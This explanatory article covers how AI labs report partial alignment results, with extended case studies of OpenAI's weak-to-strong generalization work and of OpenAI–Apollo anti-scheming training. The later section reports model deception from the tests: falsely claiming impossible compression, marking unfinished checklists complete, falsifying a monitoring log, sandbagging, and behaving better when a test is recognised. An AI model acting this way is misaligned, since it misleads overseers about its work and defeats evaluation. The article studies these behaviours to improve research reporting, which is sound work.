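# How AI Labs Report Partial Successes in Alignment Research

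## What a partial success is and where readers meet it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a model's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, all have teams that do this research and publish their findings.

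A typical alignment paper from these labs starts with an unwanted behaviour, such as deception or flattery. The researchers find a way to measure the behaviour, change how they train or supervise the model, and measure again. Other papers only build a test or demonstrate a problem. Partial success is mainly an issue for papers that propose a remedy, because only a remedy can work in some cases and fail in others.

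These papers often use three technical terms. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on extra data, to fit it to a task or make it more useful. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding the outputs its trainers want and penalising those they do not. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes out before its final answer.

### The layers of publication

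The paper itself has five parts. The title gives the result in about ten words, and the abstract gives it in a paragraph. The introduction explains why the result matters. The body covers the methods, the main results and usually the limitations. The appendix contains whatever did not fit, often including the full tables.

Readers also meet partial successes outside the paper. The lab or its partner often publishes a companion post, a web article on the same work for a wider audience. Journalists may write news reports from the post or the abstract. Many people now ask a chatbot for a summary, which nobody at the lab writes or checks.

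Labs may run several outlets for different readers. OpenAI has a main blog and a separate blog for alignment research, which the post *Hello World* introduced as a "lab notebook" for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has a similar purpose. Some results therefore have no accompanying paper, and the blog post is the fullest account available.

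In a forum discussion under *Announcing OpenAI's alignment research blog*, a Google DeepMind researcher said that DeepMind's blog is meant for safety researchers who have little time and "aren't going to read a full paper". One DeepMind paper on a training method named MONA had two companion posts. As the participants remembered it, the one on the forum LessWrong was for people deep in the safety field, and the one on the publishing site Medium was for machine-learning researchers with some interest in safety. The same researcher thought that a separate company site mainly attaches the company's brand to the work, which helps its reputation. This is one person's opinion, but it is a reasonable warning that a companion post can be publicity as well as research communication.

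Readers also meet results on Anthropic's blog index, which reduces each piece of work to a title and a blurb of a sentence or two. Even that is enough room to state a limit, so lack of space is a weak excuse for leaving out a failure altogether. One blurb describes a technique for implanting beliefs in models as succeeding "sometimes—but not always". Another entry is titled "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur", and the word "overt" keeps readers from assuming that the audit also catches saboteurs that hide.

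### Partial success and related terms

An invented example will help with the definitions. Suppose a lab's AI agent sometimes falsely reports that it has finished a job. The lab develops "receipt training", a fine-tuning method that teaches the agent to attach evidence to each claim about its work. Before the training, 20% of the agent's reports are false in each of three areas: coding, spreadsheets and web research. Afterwards, the rate is 4% in coding, 10% in spreadsheets and still 20% in web research.

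A partial success is a result in which a method improves some of the outcomes it was meant to improve, but fails or remains unproven on others. This is nothing to be ashamed of, and is probably the most common good result on a hard problem.

The headline claim is the first statement of the result that a reader sees, in a title, abstract, summary box or the opening of a post. The invented lab's headline claim might be "Receipt training cuts false reports fivefold."

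A caveat is a stated reason why a result may be smaller, narrower or less certain than the headline claim suggests, such as "We saw no improvement on web research."

A confound is another factor that changed along with the method and could itself have caused the measured improvement. For example, the agent may also write much shorter reports after the training, which leave less room for false statements.

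### Three kinds of caveat

Some caveats are about scope, meaning that the researchers tested only certain tasks and models. Such caveats do not cast doubt on the measured numbers. If the lab adds "in coding and, less strongly, in spreadsheets" to its headline claim, the claim becomes accurate.

A rival explanation is more damaging because it concerns the cause. The false reports did become rarer, but that may be because the reports got shorter, and adding a phrase about tasks would not repair the claim that the training made the agent more honest. Medicine has long dealt with this problem, and not especially well. *Transparent and complete reporting of confounding in observational research* (Larsson, 2022) describes a check of 120 randomly chosen articles from psychiatric journals. Only about 20% acknowledged that some confounding might remain after adjustment, and very few expressed any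 caution about it in the abstract or conclusions. Those were observational studies, where researchers often cannot run the experiment that would settle the matter, but an AI lab often can. The invented lab could hold the length of the reports fixed and count the false ones again. When a confound survives in a lab paper, a reader has reason to ask whether the deciding experiment was impossible, too expensive or just not done.

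The remaining kind is failure to carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on benchmarks (standardised tests) do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. One reason is that real users bring inputs unlike anything in the training data. Another is that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and may behave differently in each. Even without these problems, a gain can be limited to the setting where it was measured. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a study of automatic tuning for the software that runs language models, reports a configuration that made a task 1.17 times as fast on one machine but only 1.005 times as fast on a second machine of the same hardware model. The first measurement was correct, but it was a poor predictor of the gain on the second machine.

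### Spin

Medical researchers have studied favourable wording for years and call it "spin". *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature* (Boutron and Ravaud, 2018) defines spin as reporting that does not faithfully reflect the nature and range of the findings and that could affect readers' impression of them. The forms it lists include understating troublesome results, ignoring confounding, extrapolating to settings nobody studied, and choosing a flattering measure.

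The choice of measure is easy to underrate. "Fivefold" and "16 percentage points" both describe the drop from 20% to 4% in the invented coding tasks. If the rate had fallen from 0.5% to 0.1%, the reduction would still be fivefold, but only four reports in a thousand would have changed.

Calling something spin implies nothing about intent. Boutron and Ravaud consider it almost impossible to tell whether a given instance results from a poor grasp of method, imitation of common practice, unconscious habit or a wish to mislead. They observe that spin often favours the author's financial or intellectual interests, but an honest enthusiast would produce that pattern too. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* uses an older definition from Boutron's group that includes the phrase "from whatever motive". *A Brief Overview of Spin* contrasts the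 scientific use of the word with its use in politics, where it usually suggests a conscious and planned effort, and adds that researchers do not all agree on what counts as spin in science.

The older definition of spin does not transfer well to AI. It covers attempts to make a treatment look good when a clinical trial's primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked, shows no statistically significant benefit. Alignment papers rarely commit to one such measure in advance. The broader definition does transfer, but someone has to judge what "faithfully" requires of a particular summary.

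### The five-question check

Five questions make that judgement easier to repeat from one paper to the next:

1. Does the summary give the scope, meaning the tasks and models that the researchers tested?
2. Does it name the failure?
3. Does it put a number on the failure?
4. Does it make clear which way the caveat pushes the result?
5. Does it use a fair comparison?

The questions about number and direction have a precedent in medicine. Under the STROBE guideline for observational studies, authors should discuss "both direction and magnitude of any potential bias" (EQUATOR Network, *19. Limitations*). In the guideline's model example, from a study of how often doctors advise obese patients to lose weight, the researchers warned that their survey may have overestimated the rate. Direction matters because a caveat does not always count against a method. Imprecise measurement, for instance,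 tends to make a real effect look smaller than it is. In a list of limitations, "our measurements were imprecise" therefore suggests that the method could be better than it looks, while "our agents wrote shorter reports" suggests that it could be worse, though the two may sound equally modest.

The question about comparison comes from machine learning, where a new method's score means little without a baseline, the score of some alternative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as an experimental control, to be tuned with at least as much care and computing power as the new method. The choice of baseline can greatly change how large an improvement looks. In *AutoTuneBench*, the best result for one piece of code is 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version that the search actually improved on. Weak baselines also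 seem to be common in at least some fields. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the papers it analysed in that field included at least one result significantly worse than the value another paper had already recorded for the same method. Poor tuning is a more likely cause than bad faith. Neither study is about alignment, but a weak baseline makes any method's improvement look larger.

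Here is how the invented lab might write its abstract:

> AI agents sometimes report work they have not done. We introduce receipt training, a fine-tuning method that teaches agents to back their claims with evidence. On a suite of realistic tasks, receipt training reduces false reports by up to five times compared with the original model. Although results may vary by setting, our findings show that honest reporting can be taught.

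Suppose the body of the paper also describes an experiment in which the researchers gave the original model a one-line instruction to report only what it had done. Its false reports in coding fell from 20% to 8% without any training.

| Question | In the abstract | In the body |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "A suite of realistic tasks", no model named | Coding, spreadsheets and web research, on one model |
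| Failure named | No, only "may vary by setting" | No improvement on web research |
| Failure quantified | No | 20% before, 20% after |
| Direction of the caveat | Not given | Shorter reports probably inflate the gain |
| Fair comparison | Original model without instructions: fivefold | Original model with one line of instruction: twofold |

The abstract fails on all five, although nearly every phrase in it is technically defensible. "Up to five times" is correct for coding, and results do vary by setting. Only the last sentence clearly goes beyond the evidence, because the confound leaves open whether the agent learned honesty or brevity.

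A better version is only slightly longer: "On one model, receipt training cut false reports from 20% to 4% in coding and to 10% in spreadsheets, but left them at 20% in web research. With an instruction alone, the rate in coding was 8%. Trained agents also wrote shorter reports, which may explain part of the gain." This version would probably attract fewer readers, but they would know what the study found.

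The check tests the wording of a summary, not the quality of the research, so a careful abstract can pass even if the experiment behind it is bad. The check also can't require every caveat in 200 words, but it can reasonably require the failure or confound that would most change a reader's mind.

### Why the layer matters

Someone who reads the whole invented paper will find everything in the right-hand column of the table, but many people do not read that far. In *How, and why, science and health researchers read scientific (IMRAD) papers*, Shiely, Gallagher and Millar (2024) surveyed researchers about their reading habits. Nearly all of them (98.6%) read the abstract first, and 42 of those 149 people (28%) gave it as a point where they stop.

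That figure comes from a small sample, almost entirely European and recruited through the authors' own networks. Those who stopped at the abstract said they did so because the paper was not relevant to them, so they may not have relied on its claims. Still, the respondents were mostly experienced researchers, and it would be surprising if journalists or policy staff read further. *PRISMA for Abstracts*, a guideline for summaries of medical reviews, also assumes that some readers will see only the abstract, because they lack time or because journals charge for the full text. The second reason applies less to AI labs, which usually post their papers for free, but their readers may still lack time.

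AI-written summaries may leave out caveats that appear in the abstract. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) tested ten models and found that most made broader claims than the original texts, even when asked to be accurate. Those models are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better.

Some caveats don't appear in any layer. The EQUATOR Network cites a survey in which researchers who had published in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, described important weaknesses of their studies that they had left out of the published articles.

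## One score for uneven results: weak-to-strong generalization

Researchers can also lose sight of a failure by averaging it with successes, even when they leave nothing out. For example, OpenAI's December 2023 study of "weak-to-strong generalization" reports its failures frankly in the full text, but less frankly in the places that most readers see.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from a worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a chatbot's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind people prefer. This works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, which they may be unable to do if a future model writes a million lines of complicated code. Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether a strong model could learn to do a task well from a supervisor that does it badly.

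The researchers had no superhuman model to test, so they used a small language model in place of the human and a much larger one in place of the superhuman AI.

### How the experiment works

For each task, the researchers trained three models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small model fine-tuned on the correct answers ("true labels") to half of the training questions. It then labels the other half, with many errors.
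2. The strong student is a large model fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels, errors included.
3. The ceiling model is another copy of the large model, fine-tuned on true labels. Its score shows what the large model can do with good supervision.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining (the initial training on vast amounts of text) as the smallest. The family does not include the older GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so "GPT-2-level" means a small model in the GPT-4 family with roughly GPT-2's abilities.

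The student could have learned to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, since it was trained to match the supervisor's labels. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives a reason to hope for better. A large model has already learned a lot about most tasks during pretraining, so the weak labels might only need to point it to the right task. In nearly every setting the paper tested, the student beat its supervisor.

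To express by how much, the authors defined performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has covered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so its PGR is 50%. A PGR of 0% means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means the errors in the labels did no harm. If the student is worse than its supervisor, the PGR is negative.

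### What a single score can hide

PGR conveniently puts very different tasks on one scale, but it discards the size of the gap. On another invented task, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 62% and the ceiling model 64%. The PGR is again 50%, although the student has gained 2 points instead of 15.

The same thing happens with real results. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to supervise two students. The student with the higher PGR had the smaller gain. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues used one small language model to supervise two sizes of a medical model called Meditron. The PGRs were almost equal, but the larger student gained six times as many points.

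| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Points gained | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, DINO ResNet50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 57.8% |
| AlexNet, DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Meditron-7B | 25.7% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 0.3 | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Meditron-70B | 25.7% | 27.6% | 36.4% | 1.9 | 17.5% |

(The Meditron figures are averages over three runs, which is probably why the PGR for the smaller one doesn't quite match the scores shown.)

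PGR is also noisy when the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling model's is small. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes a 500-question mathematics test on which each question is worth 0.2 points. The supervisor scored 11.4% and the ceiling model 19.6%, so one more correct answer would raise the student's PGR by about 2.4 points. If the gap were only 2 points, the same answer would raise PGR by 10 points. A rerun on 5,000 questions gave similar results, so the noise had little effect in that case.

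A median, the middle value, hides more across many tasks. Suppose a method has PGRs of 85%, 82%, 80%, 10% and −20% on five tasks. The median is 80%. It would still be 80% if the last two values were 79% and 78%, so a reader can't tell from the median whether the method failed on two of the five tasks. OpenAI used 22 language tasks, so the ten lowest scores could fall by any amount without changing the median.

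*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reports separate scores for three of those 22 tasks, using other models. GPT-2 supervised Qwen-14B, a much larger model from Alibaba, and the researchers trained the student with OpenAI's "confidence loss" (explained below). The PGR was 61% on science questions, 27% on a reading test (CosmosQA) and −11% on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ). On BoolQ, the student scored 62.2%, below both its supervisor (64.9%) and a student trained in the ordinary way (65.9%). The median PGR across the three tasks, 27%, still suggests a modest success.

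Burns and colleagues did plot all 22 tasks separately in an appendix. But they replaced the dataset names with randomly ordered numbers "for confidentiality", so readers can see that some tasks went badly but can't tell which ones.

### Results in the three settings

The 22 language tasks were public tests of topics like ethics, common sense and science, which the researchers converted into questions with two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. With ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. The confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor was paired with the largest student.

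"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" does not make it entirely clear how much of this to credit to the confidence loss. According to the introduction, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovers about half of the gap with ordinary training and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. The results section also gives nearly 80% with the confidence loss, but only about 25% with ordinary training. The two lower figures may refer to supervisors of different sizes, but they imply that the confidence loss adds about 30 percentage points in the introduction and about 55 in the results.

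In the chess setting, the models had to find the best move in puzzles from the website Lichess. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. For a given supervisor, a larger student had a lower PGR, the opposite of the trend on language tasks.

Since small gaps caused fewer problems in chess, the researchers tried crossing a large gap in several small steps, a method called bootstrapping. The smallest model labels puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labels new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on. With two intermediate models, the final students did clearly better, especially the largest. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping helped only slightly with language tasks and not at all with reward modelling.

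Reward modelling is the closest of the three settings to how labs align models in practice. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. OpenAI used its own ChatGPT preference data. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was fairly close to them in size. An extra round of training on the conversation text, without the human preferences, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. The researchers did not know why reward modelling went so much worse than the language tasks, and listed this as an open question.

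PGR also leaves out an obvious comparison with the large model before any weak-label training. GPT-4 had seen many chess games in pretraining and could already solve some puzzles. In an appendix, the paper reports that some students with much weaker supervisors did worse on puzzles than the same large model without fine-tuning, even though they may still have beaten their supervisors and earned a positive PGR. On seven of the language tasks, putting a few weakly labelled examples into the prompt worked at least as well for the largest students as ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally beat both.

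*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes a second score that addresses part of this problem. Someone with enough true labels to train a weak supervisor could instead use them to train the strong model directly. The "outperforming ratio" divides the error of that directly trained model by the error of the student. A ratio below 1 means that direct training gave the lower error. This is a practical test for people who have a few good labels today. It is less relevant to OpenAI's analogy, in which the weak supervisor stands for human judgement and nobody has true labels for the hard cases.

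### The confidence loss and where it hurts

In ordinary training, the student's target for each question is the supervisor's label. The confidence loss mixes that label with the student's own current answer:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's answer

The labels are probabilities between 0 and 1, and the method rounds the student's answer to 0 or 1 before mixing it in. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

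Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% probability that some answer is correct, while the student gives 80%. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.30. With the confidence loss at α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student stays close to 0.80. This helps if the student is right, but if the supervisor is right, it preserves a mistake that the supervisor's label would have corrected. The confidence loss therefore relies on the student usually being right when the two models disagree.

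The results are consistent with this. The confidence loss helped most when the student was far larger than the supervisor. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also helped little or did some harm on datasets where larger models score worse even with true labels. Using it requires knowing roughly how common correct answers are, because the researchers set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of the answers in each batch counted as correct. They considered this feasible only for tasks with a small number of possible answers, which excludes most of what people use chatbots for.

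EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later repeated the experiment on 21 language datasets with the openly available models Qwen1.5 0.5B and Llama 3 8B. Students consistently beat their supervisors. Most attempts to improve on ordinary training failed, and only a variant of the confidence loss showed "possible signs" of a consistent benefit. The finding that students beat their supervisors therefore looks more solid than the benefit of the confidence loss, even though the confidence loss produced the most impressive number in OpenAI's paper.

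### Early stopping with the answers in hand

A student trained too long on weak labels starts to learn the supervisor's errors. To measure how much stopping at the best moment could help, Burns and colleagues checked the student against the true labels throughout training and kept the best version. This raised PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 points on language tasks.

Nobody supervising a superhuman model would have those true labels. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" calls this form of early stopping "cheating" and says it "does not constitute a valid method". Using the weak labels to decide when to stop on language tasks eliminated about 10 of the 15 points. The paper's highest PGR for reward modelling, about 30–40%, also depends on stopping with the true labels, so it estimates what might be possible, not what a developer could achieve with the method as it stands.

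### Two reasons the test may be too easy

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledges two important differences between its experiment and the problem it addresses, both of which would tend to make its results too optimistic.

One is that GPT-4 has had little practice at imitating small language models, whereas a superhuman model trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting what people say, including their mistakes. In an extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every question so the student could copy it. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. Real supervision would be harder to copy, but the result shows that the reported PGR depends heavily on the supervisor's answers being hard to copy.

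The other difference is "pretraining leakage". GPT-4's pretraining data very likely included material similar to many of the test questions, written by people who knew the answers. No such material would exist for abilities that no human has, so those abilities might be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this problem, because its student models had seen no image labels during pretraining and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap. But the experiment was small and in a different field, and the authors called for more work on the problem.

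### What readers learned at each layer

The abstract covers all three settings and includes the concession that "naive finetuning alone", meaning ordinary training on weak labels, is "still far from recovering the full capabilities of strong models". The next sentence reports that simple methods can often improve the results significantly, citing close to GPT-3.5-level performance on language tasks. The abstract gives no corresponding result for chess or reward modelling. A reader could reasonably conclude that simple methods mostly fix the shortcomings of ordinary training, which would be wrong for reward modelling.

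The companion post, OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), makes a bolder claim in its opening, that a GPT-2-level model can elicit "most of GPT-4's capabilities", at close to GPT-3.5-level performance. The opening does not specify the tasks. The researchers had measured answers to two-choice questions from public tests, and GPT-4 could do many other things, including chess, where the same approach was much less successful. Readers learn only in the results section that the claim concerns "NLP tasks" (natural language processing) and that the student's level was "somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5". The two descriptions are compatible if the student was near the top of that range, but the later one is less impressive. *Weak-to-strong generalization* on For Our Posterity, a co-author's own site, repeats the opening version.

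The blog post, though, reports the main failure better than the abstract does. OpenAI wrote in it that the confidence method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". This doesn't quite fit the usual assumption that a blog post oversells the results and the paper corrects it.

The next sentence is less helpful. It reports "signs of life" with other approaches and gives optimal early stopping and bootstrapping as examples. "Optimal" is accurate, but only a specialist would guess that it means using the true labels to decide when to stop, and the post doesn't indicate that the authors consider this cheating. The sentence also suggests that both approaches helped with preference data, because it comes straight after the failure there. Bootstrapping didn't help with preference data but did in chess, which the text of the post never mentions.

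The post explains that one of the two differences from the real problem, the one about imitation, could make generalization harder in future. It does not mention the other, pretraining leakage.

| Question | Abstract | Companion post | Introduction of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Three settings, but the example is only "on NLP tasks" | No tasks in the opening, "NLP tasks" further down | Three settings |
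| Failure named | Only that ordinary training falls far short | Yes, preference data | Yes, reward modelling |
| Failure quantified | No | No | No, the 10% is in the results section |
| Direction of the caveat | Not given | Given for imitation, nothing on leakage | Not given, but explained later in the paper |
| Fair comparison | No comparison with prompting alone | No comparison with prompting alone | No comparison with prompting alone |

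The best defence of "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" is its introduction, which says that results are "particularly poor" for reward modelling and that "None of our methods work consistently in all settings". It also describes the methods as proofs of concept that the researchers would not recommend deploying. Readers therefore learn what failed within the first three pages. An appendix lists many other ideas that gave little or no improvement. The researchers also kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of the development of their methods, which reduces the risk that they tuned the methods to the test.

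The abstract also does not claim a solution. It concludes that researchers can make progress on the problem today, and a large improvement on language tasks supports that even if reward modelling went badly. This is a good defence of the conclusion, but a weaker one for leaving out the reward modelling result. The abstract opens with human feedback, and reward modelling is the only one of the three settings that tests a step of that method. Adding "On ChatGPT preference data, students usually recovered only about 10%" would have taken ten words. The opening of the post is harder to defend, since adding "on language benchmarks" would have made it accurate.

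### Later work on the limits

Later experiments suggest that the uneven results were not specific to OpenAI's data. Jeon and colleagues studied supervisors labeling unfamiliar material. They trained an image classifier on normal photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. On 11 of the 19, the student performed worse than its supervisor. The confidence loss had a PGR of 68% on normal photographs, but averaged 3% across three other image collections in which the supervisor's training data came from different places or times than the images it labeled. Bootstrapping's PGR fell from 55% to 7%. Those collections differ from the normal photographs in other ways, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop. Results were also better on some text tasks. On product reviews from unfamiliar reviewers, ordinary training recovered between 11% and 50% of the gap.

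The same paper shows how PGR can make a small improvement sound large. Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, combines several weak supervisors and learns how much weight to give each. In the abstract, they write that it "outperforms alternative baselines by over 30%" on unfamiliar data, which appears to be the relative improvement in PGR. For images, they report a 55% improvement over a simple average of the same number of supervisors. RAVEN's PGR is 16.1%, compared with 10.4% for the average, and its accuracy is 51.5%, compared with 49.7%. This is a real improvement, but few readers would guess from the abstract that accuracy on images rises by only about two percentage points.

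*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the supervisor and student are close in size. This is a bad sign for the original purpose, where the gap between people and a superhuman model could be very large. But the same experiments also showed larger gains with larger students, so greater scale does not simply make results worse.

Theoretical work offers some reasons for these limits. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a lower bound on the student's error:

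student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C × √(disagreement)

Here C is a constant, and "disagreement" measures how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's. A student can be much better than its supervisor only if their predictions differ a lot. But ordinary training on weak labels reduces this difference, and reducing it too far limits how much the student can improve on the supervisor. This fits OpenAI's finding that long training is harmful, and it helps explain why a method that lets the student keep its own answers can do better.

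The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes may matter as much as the number. According to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student picks up the errors it can express with its main internal features, and the rest do not affect its test performance. Burns and colleagues had seen something similar when they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones. The student largely ignored the random errors and did much better. Human errors are rarely random, so a high PGR with one kind of supervisor is limited evidence about the PGR with another.

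Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic result in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They studied ordinary training on weak labels and "label refinement", in which the strong model corrects the labels before training. Under their assumptions, both methods leave an error that more data cannot remove. They also describe a procedure that avoids this flaw, but warn that it is idealised and may be impractical for real tasks. The limit they found therefore applies to current methods, but perhaps not to weak supervision in general.

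A strong student also needs enough pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on reward modelling for helpfulness and harmlessness, using 471 snapshots of two language models saved during pretraining. Students made from the earliest snapshots could not beat their supervisors. Later ones could, but their scores then levelled off, which the paper attributes to errors in the weak labels. This supports OpenAI's idea that weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has. The study does not settle the question of leakage, because it did not separate what the models had seen people demonstrate from what they had worked out in other ways.

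Weak supervision has turned out to work better on preference data than OpenAI's 2023 results suggested. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to label preferences for training models 14 and 28 times its size, on questions from four online forums. A separate preference model compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting models. Training on the weak model's labels scored 55.8% on average, against 53.9% for human labels. The weak model had itself learned from human labels for 30% of the data, and the study evaluated complete chatbot answers, whereas OpenAI measured the accuracy of a reward model. The results therefore do not directly replicate OpenAI's test, but they count against the idea that weak supervision cannot work for preferences.

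Claims about how much of the gap remains still vary widely. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap in earlier work and, in its subtitle, claims "near-lossless" generalization for a method that learns when to trust the supervisor. Anthropic made PGR the score that teams of Claude agents tried to raise in a 2026 study of automated alignment research. In September 2026, *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* still summarised the field's results as typically recovering "only part of the gap".

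## A large reduction with a rival explanation: anti-scheming training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, announced a training method that had cut one kind of dishonest behaviour about thirtyfold in two of OpenAI's models. After the training, however, the models' outputs also referred more often to the possibility of being in a test, and models tend to behave better when they identify a situation as a test. Even if the measured reduction is accurate, some of it may therefore have come from the models identifying the tests.

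The result appeared in three places on 17 September. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) probably had the widest audience. The companion post from its partner Apollo Research, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), covered more of the experiments. Under the same title, Balesni, Schoen and colleagues (2025) summarised the work for safety researchers on the forum LessWrong, then answered their questions with unusual frankness. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive and a co-author, also discussed it at length on two podcasts, 80,000 Hours and The Cognitive Revolution (*Can We Stop AI Deception?*).

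### A stand-in for scheming

Scheming is an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. OpenAI compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and covers their tracks well enough to look honest and unusually talented. Engineers normally train a model until the unwanted behaviour disappears from their tests. Scheming is hard to train away like this because the test results look the same whether the model has stopped scheming or now hides it better.

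Neither organisation thought that 2025 models schemed in this full sense. Apollo Research found no evidence of models proactively pursuing long-term goals of their own. The researchers therefore measured covert actions, which OpenAI defines as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". An agent that fails at a task, knows it, and reports success has taken a covert action, even if it has no plans beyond that task.

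It is doubtful that covert actions reveal much about scheming. "These covert actions are not scheming", Hobbhahn told 80,000 Hours, and even a rate of zero would not have told him much about the future systems that worry him, because the results might hardly transfer to them. In the discussion under the summary by Balesni and colleagues, Bronson Schoen, another author, called willingness to take covert actions a "very easy subset" of the problem, so a method that cannot eliminate them clearly doesn't "just work" on the harder parts. Together, these comments suggest that testing for covert actions is informative mainly when a method fails the test. A thirtyfold reduction is close to a pass, so it is weak evidence about scheming, and the few covert actions that remain matter more than their number suggests.

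### Teaching a model to reason from rules

The training method is OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which teaches a model to reason from a written set of rules, or "spec", before it acts. The anti-scheming spec fills a page at most. Its first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to assume an action would break the first rule if it is unsure, and to refuse openly when it can't comply. Some general principles rule out excuses, such as claiming that a deception serves the greater good. Hobbhahn told The Cognitive Revolution that the team deliberately kept the spec short and general because a model trained on a long list of forbidden acts might learn only the list.

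In the first phase of training, the researchers put the spec into the model's prompt and run the model on many tasks. They keep only the runs in which it does the right thing and cites the spec as its reason. Hobbhahn gave the example of keeping 1,000 runs out of 10,000. They then fine-tune the model on these runs with the spec removed from the prompt, so the model has to supply the principles from memory. The second phase is reinforcement learning on similar tasks, where the reward depends only on what the model does and the model can reason as it likes.

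The tasks that tempt the model all involve breaking a rule and hiding it. In an invented example, an agent has to send out a sales report today, but a rule requires an auditor's signature first and the auditor is on holiday. Sending the report with a made-up signature would be a covert violation. The right response is to refuse and explain the conflict. A model could earn its reward on these tasks by refusing everything, so the researchers mixed in nearly identical tasks that it can finish honestly, such as one where the auditor is at work. According to Hobbhahn's talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025), the models' covert rate on the training tasks ended up at about zero.

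In the first phase, the researchers selected runs for their reasoning, which put words into the model's mouth, as Hobbhahn acknowledged to 80,000 Hours. The model might learn honesty from this, or it might learn to recognise a certain kind of exercise and recite what the exercise calls for. The method itself makes this rival explanation plausible, and much of the team's work went into telling the two possibilities apart.

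The spec's third rule requires the model to report its own violations, but the training never rewarded the model for confessing after it misbehaved. Schoen attributed this to a lack of time.

### The tests and the main result

The researchers tested the models on 26 other evaluations, containing more than 180 environments (simulated situations in which a model works on a task). OpenAI says different researchers built these independently of the training tasks. A low rate on more missing signatures would have shown only that the models had learned the exercise. The new environments gave the models chances to misbehave in several ways, including sabotage, cheating on tasks and "sandbagging", which means doing badly on purpose.

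Hobbhahn described several of the tests to The Cognitive Revolution. In one, the model has to compress a file further than is possible, and the test checks whether it claims to have succeeded. A model once made up a quantum compression algorithm and explained its features in detail. Another test gives the model a very long checklist, which models tend to report as complete without completing it. In a third, a monitoring agent sees values above a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Some environments put the model under pressure or give it a goal, and others do neither.

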